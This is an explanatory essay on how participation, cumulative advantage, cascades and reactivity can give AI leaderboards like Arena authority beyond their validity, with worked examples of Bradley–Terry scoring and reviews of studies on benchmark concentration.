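# How participation gives AI leaderboards authority beyond their validity

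## How leaderboards rank AI models, and what authority and validity mean

An AI leaderboard publicly ranks AI models, either by their scores on a set test or by the votes of people who compare their answers. Leaderboards give developers a common way to measure models and let everyone else quickly see which one is ahead. People can also rely on a ranking because others already do, whether or not it measures the models well.

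### Fixed tests and crowd votes

The older kind of leaderboard is a public table of models' scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces the format to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, wanted to know whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. The agency set researchers narrow problems, made the training data public, and scored the results on data the models had not seen. A textbook example is MNIST, a 1998 benchmark in which models identify handwritten digits in small images and are scored on the share they get right. The best methods now score about 99.87%, which leaves almost no difference by which to rank them.

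Language models are harder to score. A benchmark such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, has an answer key and costs little to run. But *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that many real requests are open-ended and have no key. Benchmark questions also stay the same, so they can end up in the text that models train on, and a high score may then reflect memory. The paper's alternative was to take new questions from the public and let the people who asked them judge the answers.

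### One battle on Arena

That alternative went online on 24 April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research organization LMSYS. It was later renamed LMArena, then Arena in January 2026, and is now a company that sells evaluations to AI developers. The launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), described anonymous, randomized "battles" between models, scored with a rating system borrowed from chess.

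A battle starts when a visitor types a prompt on any subject. Arena draws two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled only Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation until one model seems better. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists the four buttons that end the battle: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. Votes cast with the names visible do not count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and Arena draws a new pair after every vote, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model's or a company's name, because those names could reveal who made the model.

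Some of the models in battles are unreleased and carry codenames. Providers, the companies and laboratories that submit models, test these private variants before deciding what to publish.

In March 2026 Arena began converting a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that votes from these battles have counted since 12 May. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat had an advantage. Arena added a term for each bias to its statistical model, which already adjusted for the length and formatting of answers in a similar way, known as style control.

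### From votes to scores

A plain count of wins would flatter any model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena first dealt with this through Elo ratings, the chess system, in which points change hands after each game. It then switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates one strength for every model at once from all the votes. The Arena score, R, puts that strength on a chess-like scale:

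P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A's odds of beating B are 10^((R_A − R_B)/400) to 1, so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and equal scores mean an even chance. Adding 100 points to every model's score would change no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Chiang and colleagues write the same formula with natural exponentials, and multiplying their coefficients by 400/ln 10, about 174, converts them to the Arena scale.

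Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, and C beats B in 75 of 100. Odds of 1.5 to 1 put A about 70 points above B, and odds of 3 to 1 put C about 191 points above B. C is therefore about 120 points above A, which predicts that C would win two out of three battles against A, although the two have never met. If they meet and C's win rate is different, no set of three scores can reproduce all three win rates. The fitting procedure then picks the scores that make the whole record of votes most probable. Chiang and colleagues also weight each battle by the inverse of the chance of drawing that pair, so that the pairs Arena shows most often do not dominate the scores.

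All this rests on assumptions, and Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Arena, name three.

- **Unbiased sampling.** The battles behind a score have to be representative of how the model performs. If a provider tests ten private variants and publishes only the luckiest score, the published number is too high even though every voter was honest.
- **Transitivity.** If A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. The formula in fact demands more than the right order, because the sizes of the gaps have to add up as they did in the example above. Models with different specialities can break this.
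- **A connected network.** Every model needs a chain of battles linking it to every other. If two groups of models never met, Arena could raise one whole group by 100 points without contradicting a single vote, and the gap between the groups would mean nothing.

Real votes never fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so Chiang and colleagues calculate confidence intervals with a method that stays accurate in large samples despite the mismatch. The method does not correct for a biased sample.

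Uneven numbers of battles can also distort rankings. A study by Jason Mars and colleagues, described in the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), found that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when each model had an equal number of comparisons, and that a new model could otherwise look stronger than it was. They preferred Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports. Arena has since published its ranking code, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* includes a reweighting step meant to treat models with fewer battles fairly. Reweighting can correct an imbalance in the sample, but it doesn't add votes for those models.

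### Reading a current table

In the last full week of November 2026, two Google models led Arena's text board. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese technology site, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 1527 (±10, from 4,255 votes) and Gemini 4 Argon at 1520 (±5, from 28,856 votes). By the formula, a 7-point lead means Carbon should win 51.0% of its battles against Argon, excluding ties. The gaps further down the table are not much larger.

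| Gap in Arena score | Expected win rate of the higher model | Where the gap occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | First and second place, early September 2026 |
| 7 | 51.0% | First and second place, late November 2026 |
| 26 | 53.7% | First and tenth place, late November 2026 |
| 222 | 78.2% | First place and Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model, late November 2026 |
| 400 | 90.9% | The gap that defines the scale |

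Each score also has a margin of error. Carbon's interval runs from 1517 to 1537 and Argon's from 1515 to 1525, so they overlap. If the two errors are independent, Carbon's 7-point lead has a margin of about ±11 (the square root of 10² + 5²), and the true order could easily be the reverse. To show this uncertainty, Arena publishes a "rank spread" next to each model's plain rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. On the late November figures, Carbon, Argon, Gemini 4 Neon (1512 ±8) and Meta's Muse Wonder (1512 ±6) could each be first.

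A model can drop several places even when its score barely changes. In IT之家's table for the week ending 6 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 (±5, 27,189 votes), 2 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (±4, 72,099 votes). By late November, Fable 5 had dropped to sixth with a score of 1504 (±4, 45,277 votes). It dropped because newer models had entered above it, while its own score had changed by less than the margin at either date.

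The model in first place in November also had the fewest votes of any in the top ten. Its rank calls for caution, because when many models have noisy scores, the one on top is more likely than the rest to have been lucky. Three of the top ten models in September had only a few thousand votes each, which allows a small check. As they received more votes, Claude Fable 5.1 slipped from 1504 to 1502 and Muse Spark 1.2 from 1499 to 1493, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 1494 to 1498. All three stayed inside their original margins, and three models are too few to show a pattern.

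The margins of error account for chance in the votes, but not for who the voters are, what they ask, or which variant a provider chose to publish. More votes narrow the margins but do not reduce these other errors. When Arena began counting the converted chats in May, it noted that the extra votes would tighten confidence intervals and settle ranks faster, and that they brought longer queries, harder prompts and more coding. The scores became more precise, but the new mix of prompts slightly changed what they measured.

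### Validity: what a score can support

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. The idea comes from psychological testing, where, according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), researchers needed a way to judge tests of things that can't be observed directly, such as personality. A language model's "reasoning" or "general capability" can't be observed directly either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such a quality a construct, the term psychologists use, and describes two classic checks. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should also distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). A test can also leave out important parts of what it is supposed to measure, which psychologists call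 a lack of content validity.

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a test, which is more useful for thinking about leaderboards than some philosophers' view that it belongs to the test itself. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where the measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, yield an inference I. Checking validity then means stating the inference, listing the conditions it needs, gathering evidence for and against each condition, and narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports. They had tests with correct answers in mind. Crowd votes have no answer key, so the voters' judgment becomes another condition to check.

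The claim that Gemini 4 Carbon is better than Gemini 4 Argon has weaker and stronger versions. The weakest is that Arena's own voters, with their own prompts, would prefer Carbon more often than not. That requires a fair sample and enough votes, and the overlapping intervals show that there are not yet enough votes. A stronger version is that people in general would prefer Carbon, which also requires Arena's visitors to resemble people in general. The strongest is that Carbon is the more capable model, which also requires the votes to track quality and not just appeal. Chiang and colleagues found that crowd votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which offers some support for that last condition.

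Other evidence limits what can be inferred from a model's rank on the text board. Arena (2026) heads that board with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", and its web development board has a different leader, Claude Fable 5.2, with 1822 points. Carbon is fourth there with 1769, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, absent from the text top ten, is sixth. The text board therefore gives a team little support for choosing a coding model, though it might still be sound on everyday chat.

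An Arena score also cannot show that people are satisfied. In slides for a 2024 conference, Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Chen and colleagues tested something close to this with 1.26 million blind votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed in the meantime. The share of "both are bad" verdicts on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat. People had become harder to please while their order of preference held. This is a good sign for the ranking as a ranking, but it also means that a model can keep its place while its users grow less content with it, and this would not be visible in the Bradley–Terry scores.

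### Authority: how far people rely on a ranking

Authority is the degree to which people rely on a ranking when they judge, buy, fund or build models. Reliance is hard to observe, so researchers tend to count signs of it. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) measures a benchmark's accumulated authority by its citations, stars and leaderboard entries. These counts are easy to collect, but they measure use, which doesn't always imply trust. A developer may submit a model to a leaderboard out of habit or for publicity. Singh and colleagues make a stronger claim about Arena, which they call the "de facto standard" for comparing generative models, with great influence over the media, industry and academic research.

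A ranking can have high validity and little authority, or the reverse. For example, a hospital choosing a model to summarise patient records could have its own doctors compare anonymous summaries of a few hundred real records. The result would be strong evidence for that purpose, but nobody outside the hospital would hear of it. A famous public ranking of everyday chat would be much weaker evidence for this purpose, yet the hospital's managers might find it easier to defend to their board. A benchmark can also lose validity over time but keep its authority, if people still use it after the best models have nearly solved it.

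### Four links in a loop

The process by which participation might raise authority has four links, and together they make up the participation feedback loop.

1. Attention brings submissions and votes. Providers enter their models where people are looking, and visitors vote on the site they have heard of.
2. Submissions and votes bring data and apparent precision. Providers see what users ask and which answers win, and the confidence intervals narrow.
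3. Data and precision change the ranking. A provider can tune its models to the prompts and voters of one leaderboard, or pick the variant that scores best there, and small gaps harden into an accepted order.
4. The ranking changes what the press, investors and buyers do. Their interest is new attention, and the loop starts again.

Each link needs its own evidence. A survey finding that buyers choose models by their Arena rank would be evidence about the fourth link, but it wouldn't show whether the rank was distorted. If an experiment showed that training on Arena's data raises a model's score, that would be evidence about the third link, even if no buyer cared about the score. One weak link also weakens the whole loop. If an increase in attention leads to a much smaller increase after one pass around the loop, the effect fades out. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates providers,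 an evaluator, media, a regulator, funders and consumers together to see how such effects combine. It presents the results as hypotheses to test and doesn't claim that real markets behave the same way.

Growth in participation proves little here. Arena had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models in January 2024, and by 22 November 2026 its text board alone had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Chiang and colleagues noticed early on that daily votes spiked when they added models or updated the leaderboard, which fits the first link. But AI use was growing everywhere in those years, and providers were releasing more models whether or not anyone ranked them.

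A leaderboard can also earn its authority by measuring well. Singh and colleagues, who are severe critics of Arena, accept that it rose quickly because it filled a real gap when multiple-choice tests no longer reflected how people used the models. On this explanation, people came because the ranking was informative, and their votes made it more so, since a larger sample reduces chance error. This explanation and the feedback loop both predict that attention, votes, submissions and reliance will rise together. Their predictions differ when participation rises but measurement does not improve, or when someone shows that the measurement is flawed. If people relied on the ranking only because it measured well, their reliance should then stall or fall.

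## Theory and simulation of how popular benchmarks become more popular

A benchmark can gain users because it already has many. Sociologists and economists studied this kind of growth in science, consumer fads and university rankings long before AI leaderboards existed. They described several ways something can become more popular without getting better. These ways differ in what would stop the growth. The difference matters for leaderboards because critics who expose a flaw in a ranking rely on people to stop using it.

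### Cumulative advantage

In the early 1960s, the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed Nobel laureates, who told her that famous scientists got too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little. Robert K. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) drew on those interviews and named the pattern after a line in the Gospel of Matthew that says everyone who has will be given more. His *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) described the wider process as cumulative advantage. People or institutions that start with a small advantage in ability, position or resources keep adding to it, and the gaps widen.

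Eminent scientists might get more credit because their work is better, so Merton looked for cases where two people had contributed about equally. In one case, the geneticists Richard Lewontin and J. L. Hubby published two joint papers back to back in the same journal issue, taking turns as first author. The paper with Lewontin's name first received about 525 citations and the other about 310, a difference they attributed to Lewontin already being better known in the field. But the less cited paper described a method and the other gave the results, and readers may have had more use for the results.

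Benchmarks can get a similar head start. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, developers often introduce a new benchmark together with a new model. If the model becomes popular, the benchmark may too, even if its makers never expected it to become a standard. Later researchers then cite the benchmark because earlier ones did.

Merton wrote that such gaps widen until other processes dampen them, and he warned against extrapolating from a period of rapid growth. For a benchmark, one dampening process is saturation, when the best models all score so highly that the test no longer separates them.

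### Information cascades and shared yardsticks

People may also copy one another because they treat other people's choices as evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) studied when people do best to copy earlier choices regardless of their own information, a situation it called an informational cascade.

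Suppose research teams choose one after another between two benchmarks, X and Y. Y is better, and each team runs its own trial, which is right 60% of the time. Teams can see earlier choices but not the trials behind them, and a team with evenly balanced evidence follows its own trial. If the first two teams pick X, the third should pick X even if its own trial favoured Y, because it can infer that both earlier trials favoured X. Every later team is in the same position. If the first two teams disagree, their choices cancel out and the process starts again.

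The chance that the first two trials are both wrong is 0.4², or 16%, and the chance that both are right is 36%. The field therefore settles on the worse benchmark 16/(16 + 36), or about 31%, of the time. If a hundred teams had pooled their trials and taken a majority vote, they would have chosen the worse benchmark only about 2% of the time. In a cascade, a hundred teams can appear to have endorsed a benchmark when only two trials determined the choice.

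A cascade rests on so little information that a small piece of public news can overturn it. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, lecture notes on the model from Ohio State University, gives examples of people suddenly taking up oat bran or red wine.

Coordination is harder to undo than a cascade, because it can persist even when no one is mistaken. Suppose a laboratory has time to run one more test on its new model. Benchmark X already has scores for fifty rival models, while Y, which everyone agrees is better, has scores for five. The laboratory will probably choose X, because a score is more useful when there are more scores to compare it with. Every laboratory might prefer that the whole field moved to Y, but none gains by moving alone. A respected audit could end a cascade, but laboratories that use a benchmark because their rivals do might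 keep using it.

A common task and scoreboard can also help a field focus its effort quickly. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer scientists use leaderboards, cites ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled images, and GLUE, a collection of language tasks, as examples. The drawback is path dependence, meaning that early choices narrow later ones. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* warns that dominant benchmarks reinforce the methods and research goals that suit them while stifling others. The institution that runs a dominant benchmark also gains influence, because it decides which tasks to add, how to calculate scores and what counts as failure.

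### Changing behaviour to suit a ranking

Cascades and coordination can spread a ranking without changing the things it ranks. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how those things can change in response, by interviewing people at US law schools about the annual *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. They used the term reactivity for people changing their behaviour because they are being measured.

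Espeland and Sauder described two mechanisms. The first is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Part of a law school's score came from a reputation survey, and respondents who knew little about a school could rely on its previous rank. Applicants also paid attention to small differences in rank, so a school that rose by chance could attract stronger students and deserve its new rank a few years later. The second is commensuration, the conversion of different qualities into one number. A school that trained local public defenders was now ranked on the same scale as one that trained corporate lawyers, and both had to explain their rank.

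Schools responded by moving money towards whatever the formula counted, for example by funding scholarships for applicants with high test scores. Some also gamed the formula, such as by placing lower-scoring applicants in part-time programmes that it left out.

These responses affect validity in opposite directions. A school that uses its rank to recruit better students improves, which makes the ranking more accurate, while one that moves its weaker applicants into an uncounted programme only looks better. The same could happen with AI models. A provider with a high rank may use the customers and money it wins to build a better model, or it may learn to please the voters of one leaderboard. Rank and revenue would rise together in both cases, so we cannot distinguish a good ranking from a gamed one by that pattern alone.

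### A simulation of benchmark choice

In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Manuel Cebrian, Tomomi Kito and Raul Castro Fernandez turn some of these ideas into an agent-based model, a simulation in which many simple actors follow fixed rules. In the model, popular benchmarks attract users, overused ones put users off, and new ones occasionally appear. They also measure how concentrated benchmark authority is in practice.

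At each step one new evaluator arrives. With probability γ, the evaluator publishes a new benchmark. Otherwise the evaluator picks an existing one, and the chance of picking benchmark i is

P_i = A_i^α · exp(−βO_i) / Σ_j A_j^α · exp(−βO_j)

A is the benchmark's accumulated authority. O is its "over-fit debt", a count of how often people have reused it. The chosen benchmark gains one point of both A and O, and the debts of all the others decay by a small constant δ. The exponent α sets how strongly popularity attracts people, and β sets how strongly they avoid overused benchmarks.

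If two benchmarks have authorities of 20 and 10 and equal debts, the debt terms cancel, and with α = 1.5 the leader's chance of being chosen is 20^1.5 / (20^1.5 + 10^1.5) = 89.4 / (89.4 + 31.6), or about 74%. If choice were proportional to authority, the leader would get 67% of new choices, the same as its current share of authority, and that share would stay the same on average. At 74%, its share tends to grow, and as it grows, the leader gets a still larger fraction of the next choices.

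The debt term reduces the leader's advantage. At β = 0.05, the strongest penalty in the simulation, the advantage disappears once the leader's debt exceeds its rival's by about 21 uses.

Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez ran the model for 10,000 steps with α fixed at 1.5 and δ at 0.1, varying β from 0 to 0.05 and γ from one in a million to one in 500. They measured concentration by adding up the squares of the benchmarks' shares of authority. This sum is 1 if one benchmark has all the authority and 0.2 if five benchmarks have equal shares.

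- When γ is close to zero, one benchmark ends up with nearly all the authority, however harsh the penalty for overuse.
- Once γ reaches about one in 10,000, concentration collapses to below 0.2 and stays low almost regardless of β.
- A harsher penalty moves the tipping point only slightly, so the rate at which new benchmarks appear matters much more than the penalty.

The first result depends heavily on setting α at 1.5, which builds in a strong pull towards concentration. *Organization of Growing Random Networks*, a mathematical study of networks whose new members are more likely to link to well-connected ones, proves that any exponent above 1 leads to "winner take all", where one member ends up linked to almost all the others. Cebrian and his co-authors chose 1.5 to represent the Matthew effect and did not estimate it from data on benchmarks.

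The second result is harder to explain. In the network study, one member still comes to dominate even though a new member joins at every step, so new arrivals alone do not break up concentration. The same is true of the benchmark formula without a penalty (β = 0). If a new benchmark with an authority of 1 appears halfway through a run, when the leader has 5,000, its chance of attracting the next evaluator is about 1 in 350,000, and its chance of attracting any evaluator in the remaining 5,000 steps is less than 1%.

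If β is 0.01 and evaluators have used the leader without a break, its debt is about 5,000, which divides its weight by e^50, and almost all of them switch to the new benchmark at once. By this arithmetic, new benchmarks break up concentration only if evaluators also tire of old ones. Raising the penalty may have made little difference in the simulation because a small penalty was already enough, so the third result does not show that overuse is unimportant.

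The paper doesn't give the number of benchmarks at the start of a run, which makes it difficult to tell how much of the collapse came from new entrants. Several must have already existed, because a γ of one in 10,000 produces one new benchmark per run on average, and concentration cannot fall below 0.2 with fewer than six benchmarks.

The model has no variable for validity. Two benchmarks with the same authority and debt have the same prospects, even if one measures reasoning well and the other measures nothing. The over-fit debt doesn't track quality either, since it goes up by one with every use, whether or not anyone has gamed the test. The model can therefore show that a benchmark could come to dominate without being better than its rivals, but not whether dominant benchmarks are worse or whether spreading authority over more of them would improve measurement. A hundred poor benchmarks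 with equal authority would still count as low concentration.

A simulation also cannot show that its mechanism operates in the real world. Real benchmark authority is concentrated, as the model predicts, but the same would be true if a few benchmarks were much better than the rest. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need data on benchmark quality as well as popularity, and an estimate of α from people's actual choices. If α is 1 or less, the winner-take-all result no longer follows.

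*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* comes closer to including validity, because its simulation tracks the gap between a model's benchmark score and its users' satisfaction. Language models play the actors, and each sees only the information its real counterpart would have. In the simulation, keeping some test questions secret, a popular remedy for gaming, did not always narrow the gap between scores and satisfaction. The simulated actors may not behave as companies do, but the result suggests that making a test harder to game does not necessarily make it a better guide to what users want.

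### The music-market experiment

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) provides controlled evidence that visible popularity changes which songs people choose. Its 14,341 participants, recruited mostly through a website popular with American teenagers, could listen to any of 48 songs by unknown bands. After listening to a song, they had to rate it from one to five stars and could then download it for free.

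The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to a control group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly split these participants into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so that each song had eight separate chances to succeed or fail. They measured a song's quality by its popularity in the control group.

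They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the control group. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. The second time, the participants who saw download counts got a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top, much like a leaderboard.

The table gives the results as reported in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), a later analysis of the same data. The Gini coefficient measures inequality in downloads, from 0 if every song has the same number to nearly 1 if one song has them all.

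| | Counts hidden | Counts visible |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality (Gini), random grid | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Inequality (Gini), ranked column | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Average gap in a song's share between two groups, random grid | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Average gap in a song's share between two groups, ranked column | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

All eight worlds were more unequal than the control group in both experiments. The gaps in the last two rows are in percentage points of total downloads, and they are large given that an average song's share was about 2.1%. Different songs became hits in different worlds, although every world had the same songs and participants were assigned at random. Quality still had some effect, as Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere.

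The ranked column showed which songs were popular and also put them where people would see them first. Krumme and colleagues found that control participants clicked more on songs near the top of the column, even though their order was random, so part of the extra inequality came from position on the page. A leaderboard also combines popularity and position, and the experiment cannot fully separate their effects.

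Krumme and colleagues also concluded that popularity affected which songs people tried but had no direct effect on whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Part of their evidence was indirect and came from a simulated market, in which each song had a fixed chance of being downloaded per listen and popularity affected only which songs people played. The simulation reproduced the inequality in the ranked column almost exactly (0.52 in the simulation, 0.51 in the experiment). If people choose AI models in a similar way, a high rank makes them more likely to try a model, but they then judge it for themselves.

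A longer run of the same simulation, with 100,000 listens instead of 2,500, shows both the use and the danger of a popularity signal. Downloads rose from about 39 to 51 per hundred listens, so the counts were helping people find songs they liked. Inequality also rose, to 0.69. Without visible counts, the differences between worlds almost vanished, as expected, because a larger sample averages out luck. With visible counts, most of the differences remained, so extra participation removed much less of the luck when people could see earlier choices.

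This applies less directly to voting on Arena, because voters don't see the models' names until after they vote and so cannot simply favour the current leader. Popularity can still affect which leaderboard people visit, which rankings providers enter and which models buyers try. Those choices are more like picking a song from a ranked list.

The analogy has other limits. The median participant listened to one song and downloaded none, and a bad choice wasted a few minutes. A laboratory choosing a benchmark employs experts and has more to lose. Unlike songs, models can be tuned by their providers in response to the rankings. Downloading a popular song also has no coordination value, because the song sounds the same however many people have it. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and the media add to it and people can share opinions.

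*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes a study by Muchnik and colleagues, who randomly gave more than 100,000 comments on a website an initial upvote, an initial downvote or no extra vote. Comments that started with an upvote went on to receive more upvotes. Those that started with a downvote attracted more votes of both kinds, and the upvotes made up for the initial downvote. On a leaderboard with visible votes, inflated scores might therefore last longer than deflated ones.

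### Attention and continued submissions on Digg and YouTube

*Feedback loops of attention in peer production* (Wu, Wilkinson and Huberman, 2009) examines whether attention keeps people contributing to a website. Its data covered 2.7 million stories submitted to Digg, a site where users shared and voted on news links, and 9.9 million YouTube videos, all from the sites' early years up to 2008.

One analysis covered 30,157 Digg users who had submitted at least five stories and then been inactive for three months. More than 4% of their fifth-last stories reached the front page, but only 2% of their last ones did. On YouTube, contributors' final videos were also less likely to become popular than other videos from the same weeks. People tended to stop after a submission that got little attention.

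Over two weeks in January 2008, the votes a story on Digg received were roughly proportional to its contributor's number of followers, which was roughly proportional to the contributor's number of earlier submissions. Submitting more brought contributors more followers and therefore more attention, which seemed to encourage them to keep submitting.

Wu and colleagues showed that this loop could explain why a few people contributed so much. If everyone had the same chance of success with each submission and quit after a failure, very prolific contributors would be extremely rare. If expected attention grows in proportion to n, the number of submissions a person has made, the chance of quitting after the nth is roughly c/n, where c is a constant. The number of people who stop at n submissions then shrinks only as n^−(c+1), a power law with a long tail of heavy contributors, like the one in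 the Digg data.

Of these studies, this one is closest to the first link in the participation feedback loop, where attention brings submissions, but its evidence is correlational. Users may have lost interest first, then chosen duller stories that drew less attention. Skilled contributors would also attract followers and stay longer even if attention had no effect on them. AI model providers have further reasons to keep submitting, since each new model gives them something to advertise and another chance at a high rank. A more direct test would compare how many models providers submit after one of their models lands just above or just below a prominent rank.

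## Studies of which benchmarks researchers adopt

Testing the previous section's theories on real benchmarks requires a count of how often people use each benchmark and a measure of its quality. Several teams have counted usage, but there is no agreed measure of quality.

### How unevenly researchers use benchmarks

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) is one of the broadest counts of benchmark use. It covers 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks, using data from Papers With Code, a website that collected AI papers along with their datasets and results. The most used 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%, and in computer vision the top 5% matched the other 95%. About half of the benchmarks had results from only one or two dates.

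Older datasets had more time to collect users, which accounts for part of the gap. Use was still uneven among datasets of the same age, but much less so. Among those whose first results dated from 2018, the top 22% in language and the top 21% in vision were used as much as the rest combined. Papers With Code was also incomplete, with only about a third of record-setting results by Ott and colleagues' estimate. If its contributors were quicker to enter results on famous benchmarks, the counts overstate the concentration.

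Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used the same website to ask whether researchers were converging on fewer datasets. They studied 133 research tasks from 2015 to 2020 and calculated for each the Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality from the music-market experiment:

G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2n(n − 1)x̄)

Here x_i is the number of times papers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is their average use. The coefficient is the average gap in use between two datasets, divided by twice the average use. Suppose papers have used a task's five datasets 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 times. The average use is 20 and the average gap is 25, so G is 25/40, or about 0.63.

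The median task had a Gini coefficient of 0.60 in 2020. For comparison, Koch and colleagues cite World Bank figures for income inequality, which range from about 0.25 in Slovenia to 0.63 in South Africa. After adjusting for each task's size and age, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the period. The trend was weaker in language tasks, where its direction depended on the details of the statistical model.

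Koch and colleagues found that most papers on most tasks used datasets made for a different task, even though most tasks had more datasets made for them than borrowed from other tasks. The dominant datasets came from a few elite institutions. Researchers may have chosen famous datasets over more suitable ones, or the purpose-built datasets may have been worse. The study counted how often datasets were used but did not rate their quality, so its data fit both explanations.

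### How the choice of benchmark decides the winner

Concentration matters more because reasonable benchmarks can rank the same models differently. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) tested this with SuperGLUE, which averages a model's scores on eight language tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings.

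They found the same with 32 models on 19 image tasks. A different model did best on each of everyday photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and tests of scene layout.

Many of the roughly 55 language models were variants of one design, so their scores may have been close enough for small changes to reorder them. Only six models ever came first, whichever four tasks were chosen, so the choice of benchmark only decided which of several strong models won.

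Dehghani and colleagues argue that early popularity can turn a benchmark into a standard regardless of its quality, and that peer reviewers then enforce it by asking authors why they did not test on it. Their evidence is thin. They checked the papers with more than 500 citations on improving pretrained language models, and all of them had used GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. They did not compare these with less-cited papers, so the result shows that GLUE was standard but not that reviewers made it so.

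GLUE's popularity affected research. Seven of its eight tasks required a model to compare pieces of text, which suited Transformers, the design behind most modern language models. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that other, equally practical tasks might have encouraged researchers to develop other designs.

Some standard benchmarks also had serious flaws. SNLI was for years the usual test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, but models could guess many of the answers after reading only one of the two sentences. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) surveys many such cases, including reading tests that models could pass after researchers had scrambled the words. But critics look hardest at famous datasets, and the obscure alternatives may be no better, so showing that adoption ignores quality would require examining both.

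### An index of benchmark authority

In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez built the simulation described earlier, and they also measured which institutions produce the benchmarks that attract attention. They took a registry of 248 benchmarks and gave each one an authority score based on its citations and its stars, which are bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub:

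authority = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars)

They divided each benchmark's score equally among its authors' institutions, then added up each institution's shares. Across 424 institutions, the Gini coefficient was about 0.89. The top institution had 31% of all authority, and the top three had nearly half. Model production looked less concentrated. In a separate catalogue of 418 models, the most prolific producer had released about 17%, and the top eight had released about half.

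Because of the logarithms, a benchmark with 1,000 citations and 1,000 stars has only 1.5 times the authority of one with 100 of each. An institution gains more from writing two modest benchmarks than one famous one, so its total depends heavily on how many benchmarks it has helped to write. The index therefore measures who produces benchmarks more than whose benchmarks people use.

The paper gives several Gini coefficients, and they describe different things:

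- 0.89 is for authority across institutions.
- 0.889 is for the number of benchmarks from each country, with the United States, China and the United Kingdom together producing more than 80%.
- 0.477 is for the number of links that each benchmark, author and institution has in a network of all three.
- 0.675 is the starting point of a table that adjusts authority for the age of benchmarks. The table calls this "benchmark authority" and does not explain why it differs from 0.89. The adjustments lower it by between 4% and 14%.

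A larger problem with the 31% share is that the paper also gives the institutions' sum of squared shares, the measure of concentration from its simulation, as 0.042. An institution with 31% would contribute 0.096 by itself, so the two figures cannot describe the same distribution. If 0.042 is right, no institution has more than about 20%, which is not far above the top model producer's 17%.

The contrast with model production is also shaky because Cebrian and his co-authors weighted benchmarks by attention but counted every model equally, regardless of how many people used it. If they had weighted models by number of users, model production might have looked just as concentrated.

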